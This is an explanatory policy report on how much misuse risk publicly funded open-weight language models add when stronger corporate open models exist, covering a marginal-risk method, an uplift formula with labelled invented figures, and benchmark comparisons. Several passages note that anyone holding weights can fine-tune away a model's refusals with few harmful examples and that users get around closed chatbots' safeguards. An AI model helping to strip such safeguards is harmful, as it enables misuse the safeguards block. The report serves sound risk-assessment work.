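# How much risk publicly funded open AI models add when corporate open models are already stronger

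## Publicly funded open models and the argument about their risk

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next words, then trained further to answer questions, translate or write code. Since 2023 many governments have funded their own models, often because they want better coverage of a national language or fear dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. Most of them let anyone download the models, including criminals and hostile states. This creates a diffusion risk, the danger that a release spreads a harmful capability to people or states that lacked it. One reply is that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and other companies already give away stronger models, so a weaker publicly funded one should offer wrongdoers almost nothing new.

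### Weights and kinds of openness

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its predictions improve. These numbers, called parameters or weights, hold nearly everything the model has learned. Developers usually state a model's size as its number of parameters. The weights are stored as files. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the United Arab Emirates, describes models whose weights range from 2.2 gigabytes, small enough for a phone, to 758 gigabytes. Anyone with a model's files and suitable hardware can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, which means altering it by training it on new examples.

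The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes seven levels of openness, from models that outsiders cannot access at all to models that they can study and change in every part. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model through an app or a programming interface, so the company can watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

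An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The common label "open source" fits these models poorly because developers usually withhold the training data and training code, and Meta's licence also restricts what users may do.

A fully open model is released with its training data, code and training recipe as well as its weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss model, adds a fifth item that developers should publish, the model's values, in the form of a written charter for its behaviour. The K2 Team's release of six models includes 380 checkpoints (snapshots saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories. This extra material matters for risk as well as for scholarship, because tests of which model is stronger evaluate the weights, not what a capable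 reader could do with the data and the recipe.

### Why a release is permanent

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) centres its guidance on this asymmetry. It was written by Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model, which is a real barrier for casual users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copies on private disks or posted elsewhere remain. Open models are also harder to repair, because the publisher can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it, while the operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

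The safeguards are no more secure, because anyone who holds the weights can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Tse and colleagues note that a small number of harmful examples is enough. Once one skilled team has posted an altered copy, people with no skill can download it. The original developer sees none of this because the model runs on other people's machines. Misuse also crosses borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem.

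Some developers therefore release in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The Swiss team takes a milder approach, requiring people to accept an acceptable-use policy before they can get Apertus 1.5. This gives the team a record of who agreed and a way to send them updates, but no control over the copies.

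### The models that governments pay for

The fullest count of such efforts is the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. "Sovereign AI" is a loose term. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* defines an Index project as a government-backed initiative with an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. The Index leaves out the United States and China. Its first edition covers 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions as of January 2026, and 50 of the projects are language models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), an essay by one of the Index's co-authors, breaks those 50 down by release status and by how they were built.

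| Release | Projects | Construction | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, permissive licence | 26 | Trained from scratch | 17 |
| Open weights with some restrictions | 11 | Built on an existing open model | 19 |
| Announced as open, not yet released | 6 | Both | 4 |
| Closed | 3 | Not disclosed | 10 |
| Unclear | 4 | | |

So 43 of the 50 are open or due to be. The Index has since grown. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, and about 63 of those projects concern models.

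*Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) gives some reasons why a government that wants national control over AI might still release its models for free. Free models spread the country's language and culture cheaply, attract foreign partners, and provide a substitute if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

The 43 models only roughly match the definition of "public model" used here, which is a model that a state or public institutions wholly or largely pay for and release with open weights. Government backing takes many forms. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts private firms among the builders of government models if the state has enough leverage over them. South Korea's A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model in the Index, received state grants, but the telephone company SK Telecom led the work and obtained the processors itself. Nobody has disclosed how the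 costs were split.

Five families of models are enough to show the range:

- Apertus is the work of ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, which trained models of 8 and 70 billion parameters from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages and later added images and sound.
- EuroLLM comes from a group of mostly European universities and companies, and its largest model, the subject of *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), has 22 billion parameters and covers all 24 official languages of the European Union and 11 others.
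- OpenEuroLLM is a separate EU-funded consortium of 20 institutions with a budget of €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*; it had released only small reference models by March 2026, when OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) announced plans for an 8-billion-parameter model and a larger one after it.
- SEA-LION, which the Singaporean government launched in 2023 with about $52 million, serves 11 Southeast Asian languages.
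- K2 is the family of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates, whose newest release, K2-Horizon, consists of six fully open models with up to 375 billion parameters. It has no connection with Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

The amount of evidence needed to assess a model's added risk depends partly on how the team built it. Of the 40 projects that disclose their method, 23 start at least partly from somebody else's weights, most often Llama. AI Singapore, the programme behind SEA-LION, trained its first models from scratch but later built on other developers' models. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes a version of SEA-LION v4 built on Google's Gemma 3, and TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports another built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. When the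 parent model is already public, the release adds only what came from the further training. When a model is trained from scratch, evaluators have to measure whether a company already offers something as good.

### The argument in five steps

The case for publishing publicly funded open models without much fear of misuse depends on comparing them with corporate open weights. These are the open-weight models that companies release, such as the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Kimi families.

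1. Public models trail corporate open weights.
2. A model that trails in general also trails at dangerous tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon.
3. The actors people fear can get and use the stronger models.
4. Those stronger models will stay available.
5. So publishing the public model adds little risk.

The conclusion is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. Tse and colleagues take the closest published position. They think a model adds minimal risk if it "merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere", and that releases well below the frontier need only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community and industry.

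Their frontier, however, is the best closed models, while the five steps use a different baseline. A model could be well below the best closed systems and still be the strongest that anyone can download, so releasing it would give people capabilities they could not previously get without a company watching. Corporate open weights are the better comparison here because their users can also strip the safeguards and work unobserved. They are also fairly strong, with the leading closed models less than a year ahead of them according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February.

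The argument also covers only misuse. Tse and colleagues treat accidents separately, such as a flaw in a widely used model that passes into every application built on it. The existence of a better model does not protect a hospital that adopts a faulty public one.

Premise 1 is well supported for the group as a whole. Xu and colleagues write that fully open models, their own field, still trail open-weight ones. CNAS found in August 2026 that every from-scratch model in its Index lagged far behind the frontier, and that about two-thirds had fewer than 70 billion parameters, against 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. But the premise has exceptions. Three months later, the K2 Team released a model that, in the team's own tests, ranked first or second among five open-weight models on most coding and tool-using tasks, though Kimi K3 was not among the five. Public models also may not stay small. The European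 Commission has picked a consortium to build an openly available model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*.

One objection to premise 2 is that a general ranking is an average across tasks. The first SEA-LION models had at most 7 billion parameters and did much worse overall than OpenAI's GPT-4, yet Chavez reports that they were better at judging the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages. That skill is harmless, but a model that is weaker overall might also lead in a harmful one, most obviously fraud in a language that the big companies neglect. Fully open releases raise a further doubt, because a ranking of models doesn't measure what a rival state might learn from the published data and code.

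Differences in hardware and skill weaken Premise 3. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A swindler with only a laptop gains nothing from Kimi K3 being free. For that person, the relevant alternative to a small public model is a corporate model of similar size. The baseline, meaning the tools an actor could already use without the release, therefore varies from one actor to another.

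Premise 4 is a forecast about companies, and it is in doubt because both Meta and Alibaba have signalled that they may keep future models closed. Today's corporate open models will remain in circulation, since nobody can recall published weights.

Someone could accept all four premises and still object to the word "little" in the conclusion. Both Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable to a developer judging it separately. The first edition of the Index alone counts 37 projects with open weights and six more that have announced open weights, so a series of individually sound decisions could still raise the total risk.

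## What marginal risk means and how to calculate it

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if a government publishes its model minus the expected harm if it does not. Absolute risk is the total expected harm people could do with the model, including harm they could do equally well without it. A model that describes a dangerous pathogen has some absolute risk, but if Wikipedia has the same description, the marginal risk of the model's description is close to zero.

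The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a "high-level consensus" that people should assess open models by their marginal risk, relative to closed models and other existing technologies. The report's definition of marginal risk covers decreases as well as increases, because a release can also help defenders.

A model's place in a ranking by average score gives some indication of its marginal risk but can't replace measuring it. The average combines tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, many of which have little to do with crime. The ranking also leaves out search engines, the cost of running each model and any help a criminal can get from other people.

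### Six steps for assessing a release

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a six-step method adapted from threat modelling in computer security. Most of the 25 co-authors came from universities and non-profit groups, but a few worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which have a stake in openness. AI Singapore, for example, could use the method to find out whether a new SEA-LION model would help people who send fraudulent emails in Thai.

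1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, the way it would work, and the people who would do it and their resources. Here the threat might be a small gang that poses as a bank. Tse and colleagues offer a scale of four actors: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of a model developer. Large AI companies already describe the actors that worry them, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), so AI Singapore would not have to start from nothing.
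2. Establish the existing risk. How much Thai-language fraud is there already, what do victims lose, and how do gangs write their messages now?
3. Establish the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out many fraudulent messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. The assessor would have to check whether the filters work as well in Thai as in English.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. This means testing whether SEA-LION's messages get past the filters, or fool readers, more often than messages from the tools that the gang already has. A folder of convincing Thai emails would not be enough, since another model or a member of the gang might write equally convincing ones.
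5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Thai banks could use the same model to detect fraud, which would offset some of the harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast gangs take up new tools and how far the cost of running models will fall.

Kapoor and colleagues then used these steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different commonly cited misuse, and judged six incomplete. Most described a threat clearly but were weak on the comparison in step 4. The studies of tailored phishing emails, malware, disinformation and bioweapons gave no evidence of marginal risk, while those on voice-cloning scams and non-consensual sexual images gave some. The disinformation study, by Musser, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it did not count the cost of maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators, which Kapoor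 and colleagues expect to be larger. The bioweapons study, by Gopal and co-authors, did not compare the model's answers with what anyone can find online.

Only the study of child sexual abuse material by Thiel and co-authors completed all six steps. It first measured the existing problem, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of such material on the forums examined. It then traced most of the computer-generated images to Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available image models.

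Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. But on its own, it cannot show whether open models have increased a risk, so the gaps in this literature don't support the case for or against publishing them.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They rated it as considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for years, but that takes skill, whereas anyone can use an open image model that somebody else has fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Many of these image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook. The harm came from how easy the models were to adapt and use, and a small public model could be just as easy.

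The verdict on software flaws needs new evidence. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model to automate the search for flaws. As an illustration, they showed ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 both spotting a known error in a short piece of real code. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that by July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Defenders have gained from the same progress, so the verdict may still be right.

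Both verdicts also concern all open models together, compared with a world that has none. A government deciding whether to publish one more model faces a narrower question, because hundreds are already in circulation. Another model can add no risk even if open models as a whole pose a considerable one.

The method has limits that its designers acknowledge. It covers only known kinds of misuse, and it gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of not releasing. It is therefore not enough on its own to decide whether to publish a model.

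### The American government's version

The US government addressed marginal risk in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden's executive order on AI had called for a report on open models, and NTIA gathered 332 public comments before publishing it.

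NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models too small or too weak to fall within the report's scope.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open weights already in circulation.

The last condition makes existing open models part of the baseline, as the argument for public models does. The middle condition suits public models less well, because NTIA's report deals with models of at least tens of billions of parameters and treats those below 10 billion as part of the background. The report would not cover the smaller Apertus model or the first SEA-LION models. NTIA admits that this is a weakness, since newer small models can match older, larger ones.

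NTIA wanted a marginal risk test so that government would not restrict open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it warned that the comparison "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist.

NTIA concluded that the evidence available in 2024 was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to monitor the risks and track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. In Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), the agency's head said that the government could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems very precisely. This is difficult partly because researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that a release was dangerous may arrive too late to undo it.

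American policy has since moved to a different test. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. In June 2026 he ordered security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and use it to decide which models count as "covered", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The resulting review is voluntary, and the version officials presented to companies that August exempted open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report, adds that the review applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that open models might have to undergo it later if they make a breakthrough.

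The exemption may not last. At the same meeting, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described reported preparations for that extension. The White House had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders could not check whether it compares a new model with tools that people already have (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

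Researchers still accept the idea of marginal risk but rarely measure it. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

### A formula for added risk

Kapoor and colleagues describe their method in words, but the comparison at its centre also fits into a short formula. Take a type of actor, a, and a harmful task, t. Let S(a, t) be the actor's chance of success with the new model, and B(a, t) the chance of success with the best baseline tool. The added uplift is:

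U(a, t) = max(0, S(a, t) − B(a, t))

The "max" turns negative results into zero, because someone with a better tool can simply ignore the new model. To get from uplift to risk, multiply by the number of actors of that type, n(a), by the likelihood that each one attempts the task, q(a, t), and by the harm that a success would do, h(t). Then add up the results for every type of actor and every task:

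Added risk = Σ n(a) × q(a, t) × U(a, t) × h(t)

Good figures for n, q and h are hard to find, but they aren't needed if, for every actor and every task that matters, some baseline tool is at least as good as the new model. Under this condition, called task-wise dominance, S is never greater than B, so every U is zero and the added risk is zero, however many criminals there are and however much harm they could do. The baseline tool can differ between actors and tasks. One company's model might be best at coding and another's at chemistry, while an ordinary search engine is good enough for a third task.

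A lower average score does not establish dominance. The following numbers are invented to show why.

| Task | Public model | Best baseline tool | Added uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw in a program | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Write a successful scam email in Thai | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Solve a mathematics problem (harmless) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 | |

The public model is far behind on average but still adds 0.10 on the scam task. Its weaker results on the other two tasks don't offset this, because a scammer will use it only where it helps. Leaving the harmless task out of the average would still hide this added risk, since the two tools would then tie at 0.35.

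Suppose, again with invented figures, that 200 scammers could use either tool, that one in ten makes an attempt, and that each success costs a victim €10,000. Across those 20 attempts, the release leads to two extra successful scams and an expected loss of €20,000. A much smaller uplift can matter more if success would do more damage. On a task where success would do €1 billion of damage, an uplift of 0.001 adds €1 million in expected harm per attempt.

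A positive result depends on how thoroughly the evaluators searched for alternatives. If they had overlooked another corporate model that scores 0.55 on the Thai emails, the true uplift would be zero. A claim of dominance could be overturned by a single untested task. Nobody can list every harmful task for a general-purpose model, so evaluators can show dominance only on the tasks they tested.

Chance can also distort the estimate. If evaluators tried each tool 100 times on the scam task, the measured difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be due to luck. With 1,000 tries each, the standard error would fall to about 0.02. The formula makes this problem worse by discarding negative differences. If two models are equally good at everything, the new one will still score slightly higher on some tasks and slightly lower on others by chance, and the formula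 will count only the apparent gains.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that actors know which tool is best and choose it, but real criminals may not. A national model tends to get publicity at home, and a local scammer might use it without having heard of Qwen. If the scammer's real alternative was a search engine with a success rate of 0.25, the public model would add 0.25 on the scam task instead of 0.10. Ignorance can also reduce harm, since someone who uses a familiar national model instead of a stronger corporate one is less effective, but the formula counts this benefit as zero.

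It also treats the tools as alternatives, although people can combine them. A gang could plan a fraud with a strong corporate model and use the public model to translate the messages into natural Thai. If frauds using both models succeeded 60% of the time, releasing the public model would add 0.20, more than it adds when used alone. A developer could also use a fully open model's data and code to improve a different model.

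The success rates S and B must also reflect what each actor can achieve on their budget, which a benchmark run on a laboratory's hardware doesn't measure. Renting servers only partly substitutes for owning them. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies that host open models for paying customers know which models those customers use, so they can do some monitoring. A criminal who fears detection may therefore prefer a weaker model on a private laptop.

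Finally, the formula describes a single moment. It assumes that the baseline persists, as premise 4 of the argument does, and that defences stay constant. Defences do change, which is why Kapoor and colleagues' method includes its fifth step. The formula also assumes that the release does not alter the number of attempts. A well-publicised free model might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried, which could cause extra harm even if the model is no better than what they could already get.

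### Choosing the baseline

Much of the disagreement about open models comes from different choices of B. The obvious candidates are web search, closed chatbots, corporate open models with their safeguards intact, and the same corporate models with their safeguards stripped. Evaluators must also decide whether to test the public model as released or with its safeguards stripped. The next table uses invented numbers for one harmful task, on which the public model succeeds 12% of the time as released and 30% of the time once stripped.

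| Baseline | Success with the baseline | Added by the public model as released | Added by a stripped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Closed chatbot | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Corporate open model, intact | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Corporate open model, stripped | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The same release can thus appear to add anything from nothing to 0.20.

The Apertus team uses web search as its comparison, which has also been central to the dispute over bioweapons. Researchers have shown that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Critics reply that this information is already on the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave no significant advantage over internet access. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar baseline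 for attacks such as phishing and ransomware. It first estimates the risk if attackers made no significant use of AI, then the amount added if all of them used it fully. This is a sensible way to measure how much AI as a whole contributes to crime, but the result would be far too high as an estimate for one public model because it would include the risk that existing models already add.

A company's controls on a closed chatbot hinder some kinds of misuse more than others. A request for help with a bioweapon is plainly suspicious, but a request to find flaws in code may come from the programmer who wrote it, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably tell such users from attackers. For such tasks, a closed chatbot is nearly as useful to a criminal as it would be without the controls. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are safe in general,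 since users have found ways around the safeguards. The formula should therefore use the success rate of someone who is trying to get past the safeguards.

A corporate open model with its safeguards intact is a poor baseline for determined criminals, who have no reason to keep those safeguards. They can also fine-tune a model to perform better at the harmful task itself, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The same baseline can be poor for people without technical skills, because they can download a copy from which somebody else has removed the safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore advise against considering any one type of actor in isolation.

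Corporate models stripped of their safeguards are the most demanding of the four baselines in this example, and they best fit an argument about what criminals can already download. For a fair comparison, evaluators have to strip the public model as well. Comparing a public model that still has its safeguards with a stripped corporate one would show zero added risk, which would mean very little. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, which includes fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes before measuring it. The comparison also becomes more permissive each time anyone publishes a dangerous model, and small additions to risk can still accumulate over many releases.

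B is the best tool available to the actor, so evaluators need to include all four tools rather than pick one. Adding a tool to the list can lower the added uplift but never raise it, so a test against web search alone gives an upper limit. If even a stripped and fine-tuned public model does no better than web search on a task, it cannot do better than the best available tool, and evaluators don't need to test the corporate models on that task. If it does beat web search, the marginal risk is still unknown, and evaluators need to run the more expensive comparison with all four tools.

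A government that has already trained a model can also compare publishing it with a more limited release, such as a chatbot on servers it controls. Kapoor and colleagues allow for such hypothetical baselines. If corporate models stripped of their safeguards are at least as good at every harmful task, keeping the weights private prevents no misuse under the formula's assumptions. But if the public model is the best tool for Thai scams, publishing the weights gives up the chance to detect scammers and cut them off that hosting would provide.

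## How far public models trail corporate open weights

Premise 1, that public models trail corporate open weights, is about general ability. The most useful evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, the team behind Apertus, who ran the two Apertus 1.5 models and 14 others, including both predecessors, through the same tests with the same software. This avoids most of the problem with developers' own scores, which are often hard to compare because each team words the questions and marks the answers differently.

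### Results on three common tests

Three of the tests cover general knowledge, science and mathematics:

- MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, engineering and psychology. Most have ten possible answers, so guessing earns about 10%.
- GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for other people even with a search engine. Each has four possible answers, so guessing earns 25%.
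- MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, which *EuroLLM-22B* places at high-school and early undergraduate level. The model has to produce the answer itself, so guessing earns almost nothing.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Kind | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Public | 48.8 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| EuroLLM 22B | Public | 49.1 | 32.1 | 43.2 |
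| Apertus 1.5 70B | Public | 56.4 | 32.1 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Corporate | 48.4 | 26.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Corporate | 76.0 | 57.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Corporate | 81.9 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Corporate | 84.8 | 72.1 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Corporate | 71.1 | 58.5 | 75.0 |

The larger Apertus model trails Gemma 4 by 28 points on MMLU-Pro, 40 on GPQA and 32 on MATH-500, although Gemma 4 has fewer than half as many parameters.

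The GPQA result is even weaker than it looks. Suppose that a model either works out an answer or picks one of the four at random. The share of questions it works out is then:

(score − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25)

This comes to about 9% for the larger Apertus and 63% for Gemma 4.

Size does not explain the gap. Qwen3.5 9B is small enough for a good laptop, yet it beats the 70-billion-parameter Apertus on all three tests. A swindler who can't run a large model can therefore still choose a corporate model that is stronger in general. But not every corporate model is ahead. Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 only ties with the larger Apertus on MMLU-Pro and scores 14 points lower on MATH-500.

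Nemotron's result partly reflects the test conditions. For this comparison, Xu and colleagues turned off every model's "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Thinking usually helps with mathematics. It raised the larger Apertus's score on MATH-500 from 64.0% to 73.6%, but did not raise its score on GPQA. Nemotron, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 also have this mode, so people who turn it on will probably get better results than these.

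On the other hand, the scores may exaggerate the corporate lead. All three tests have been public for years, so their questions may be in the models' training data. 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, a column by a South Korean professor, points out that companies that compete on scores also have a reason to train for the tests. These effects are unlikely to account for 40 points, though.

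Firms that have tried Apertus also report a gap. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, the Zurich agency Liip says it hasn't used Apertus in client projects because it felt the model wasn't ready. Artificialy, a company in southern Switzerland, uses Apertus extensively and often prefers it for translation, but finds it weaker than other open-weight models at carrying out multi-step tasks on its own.

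### The strongest open weights of late 2026

The corporate models in the table are small or mid-sized, and companies also give away much larger ones. Developers usually report these larger models' results on harder tests, because the best models now answer nearly every question on the older tests correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, combines nine such harder tests into an Intelligence Index covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The firm now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH-500 as legacy evaluations.

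In version 5 of the index, from October 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 46 points. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. Moonshot did not post Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the larger Apertus. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 followed Kimi K3.1 Pro with 32 points each. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists the French company Mistral's Mistral Large 4 at 26.

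Alibaba's Qwen family shows how quickly mid-sized models are improving. In August, Willison (2026) reported that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the previous version of the index, one point behind GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion). The Qwen model in the Apertus comparison is an earlier one of the same size. Xu and colleagues already had the newer model, which they used to write some of their training examples.

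Apertus therefore trails the best open weights by more than the first table shows, but the gap can't be stated in points because the tests differ. The gap may be smaller on the hardest tasks because nearly all the models fail them. One part of the index, Terminal-Bench-Science, has 70 research tasks that a model must carry out on a computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed 34% of them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%. Most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tested completed less than 10%, so a public model can't trail most corporate ones by much on tasks like these.

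Corporate open models also fell further behind the closed leader when the version changed. The best of them trailed by 3 points on version 4.3 and by 12 on version 5, which relies more on private questions and answers. The older tests may have understated the gap, either because the questions had leaked or because they were too easy to show differences between the best systems.

### The gap in time

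The lag can also be measured in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A Mozilla report put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at about four months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*).

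Apertus lags much further behind. Artificialy's head of language processing told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was around two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. This is one firm's estimate and compares Apertus with closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open ones, which would still leave Apertus 1.0 more than a year behind the best corporate open weights.

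The release dates of the Llama models are consistent with a lag of roughly two years. The smaller version of Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, scores within a point of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro and GPQA and slightly higher on MATH-500. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B in July 2024. The larger version of Apertus 1.5 still scores well below Llama 3.3 70B, which came out in December 2024, so it is at least 19 months behind a model of the same size.

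The Swiss team behind Apertus has nevertheless improved its models quickly. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the larger model's score rose from 44.7% to 56.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 34.4% to 64.0% on MATH-500. Companies were improving their models at the same time, so Apertus still trails them.

### Why public models trail

Computing power is the most obvious cause. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic needed to train a model from its size and the amount of text, which developers count in tokens (words or parts of words):

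operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

EuroLLM 22B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations. Apertus 70B has now been trained on about 17 trillion, which took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or 13 times as many. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes the consortium's first experimental model of that size, which was trained on about 10 trillion tokens using 1,024 processors. By the same calculation, it took about as many operations as EuroLLM 22B.

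Public computers have other users, and Apertus already takes a significant share of the available Swiss public resources. Its community lead acknowledged to Swissinfo that people disagree about this allocation. South Korea is spending more, and its developers see model size as essential. A co-head of LG AI Research says in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026) that small models alone can hardly close the gap with the global technology companies.

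But more training compute does not guarantee a better model. Apertus 70B used 13 times as much as EuroLLM 22B, yet it is only 7 points ahead on MMLU-Pro and level with it on GPQA.

Restrictions on training data also contribute to the gap. The Apertus team trains only on openly available text and leaves out material with restrictive licences. If a website's owner now opts out of automated collection, the team also removes pages that others collected from the site earlier. An AI Singapore official told Swissinfo that such limits reduce a model's general capabilities, while Artificialy described the effect as a slight quality gap, but neither gave a figure.

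Full openness alone can't explain the gap. OLMo 3.1 32B, a fully open model from the American non-profit Ai2, is less than half the size of Apertus 70B but beats it by 10 points on MMLU-Pro and 16 on MATH-500.

About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, while Swissinfo cites estimates of around 10% for current models. A test in English measures little of what a model learns from Romansh or Swiss German.

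The last cause is post-training. The main training run produces a base model, which can only predict text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Xu and colleagues tested both base and finished models, so their results show roughly at which stage each gap appears. The prompts differed between the two rounds of testing, so small differences in the next table mean little.

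| Model | Base model, MMLU-Pro | Finished model, MMLU-Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 22B | 36.8 | 49.1 | 12.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 43.8 | 56.4 | 12.6 |
| K2-V2 70B | 45.4 | 73.3 | 27.9 |
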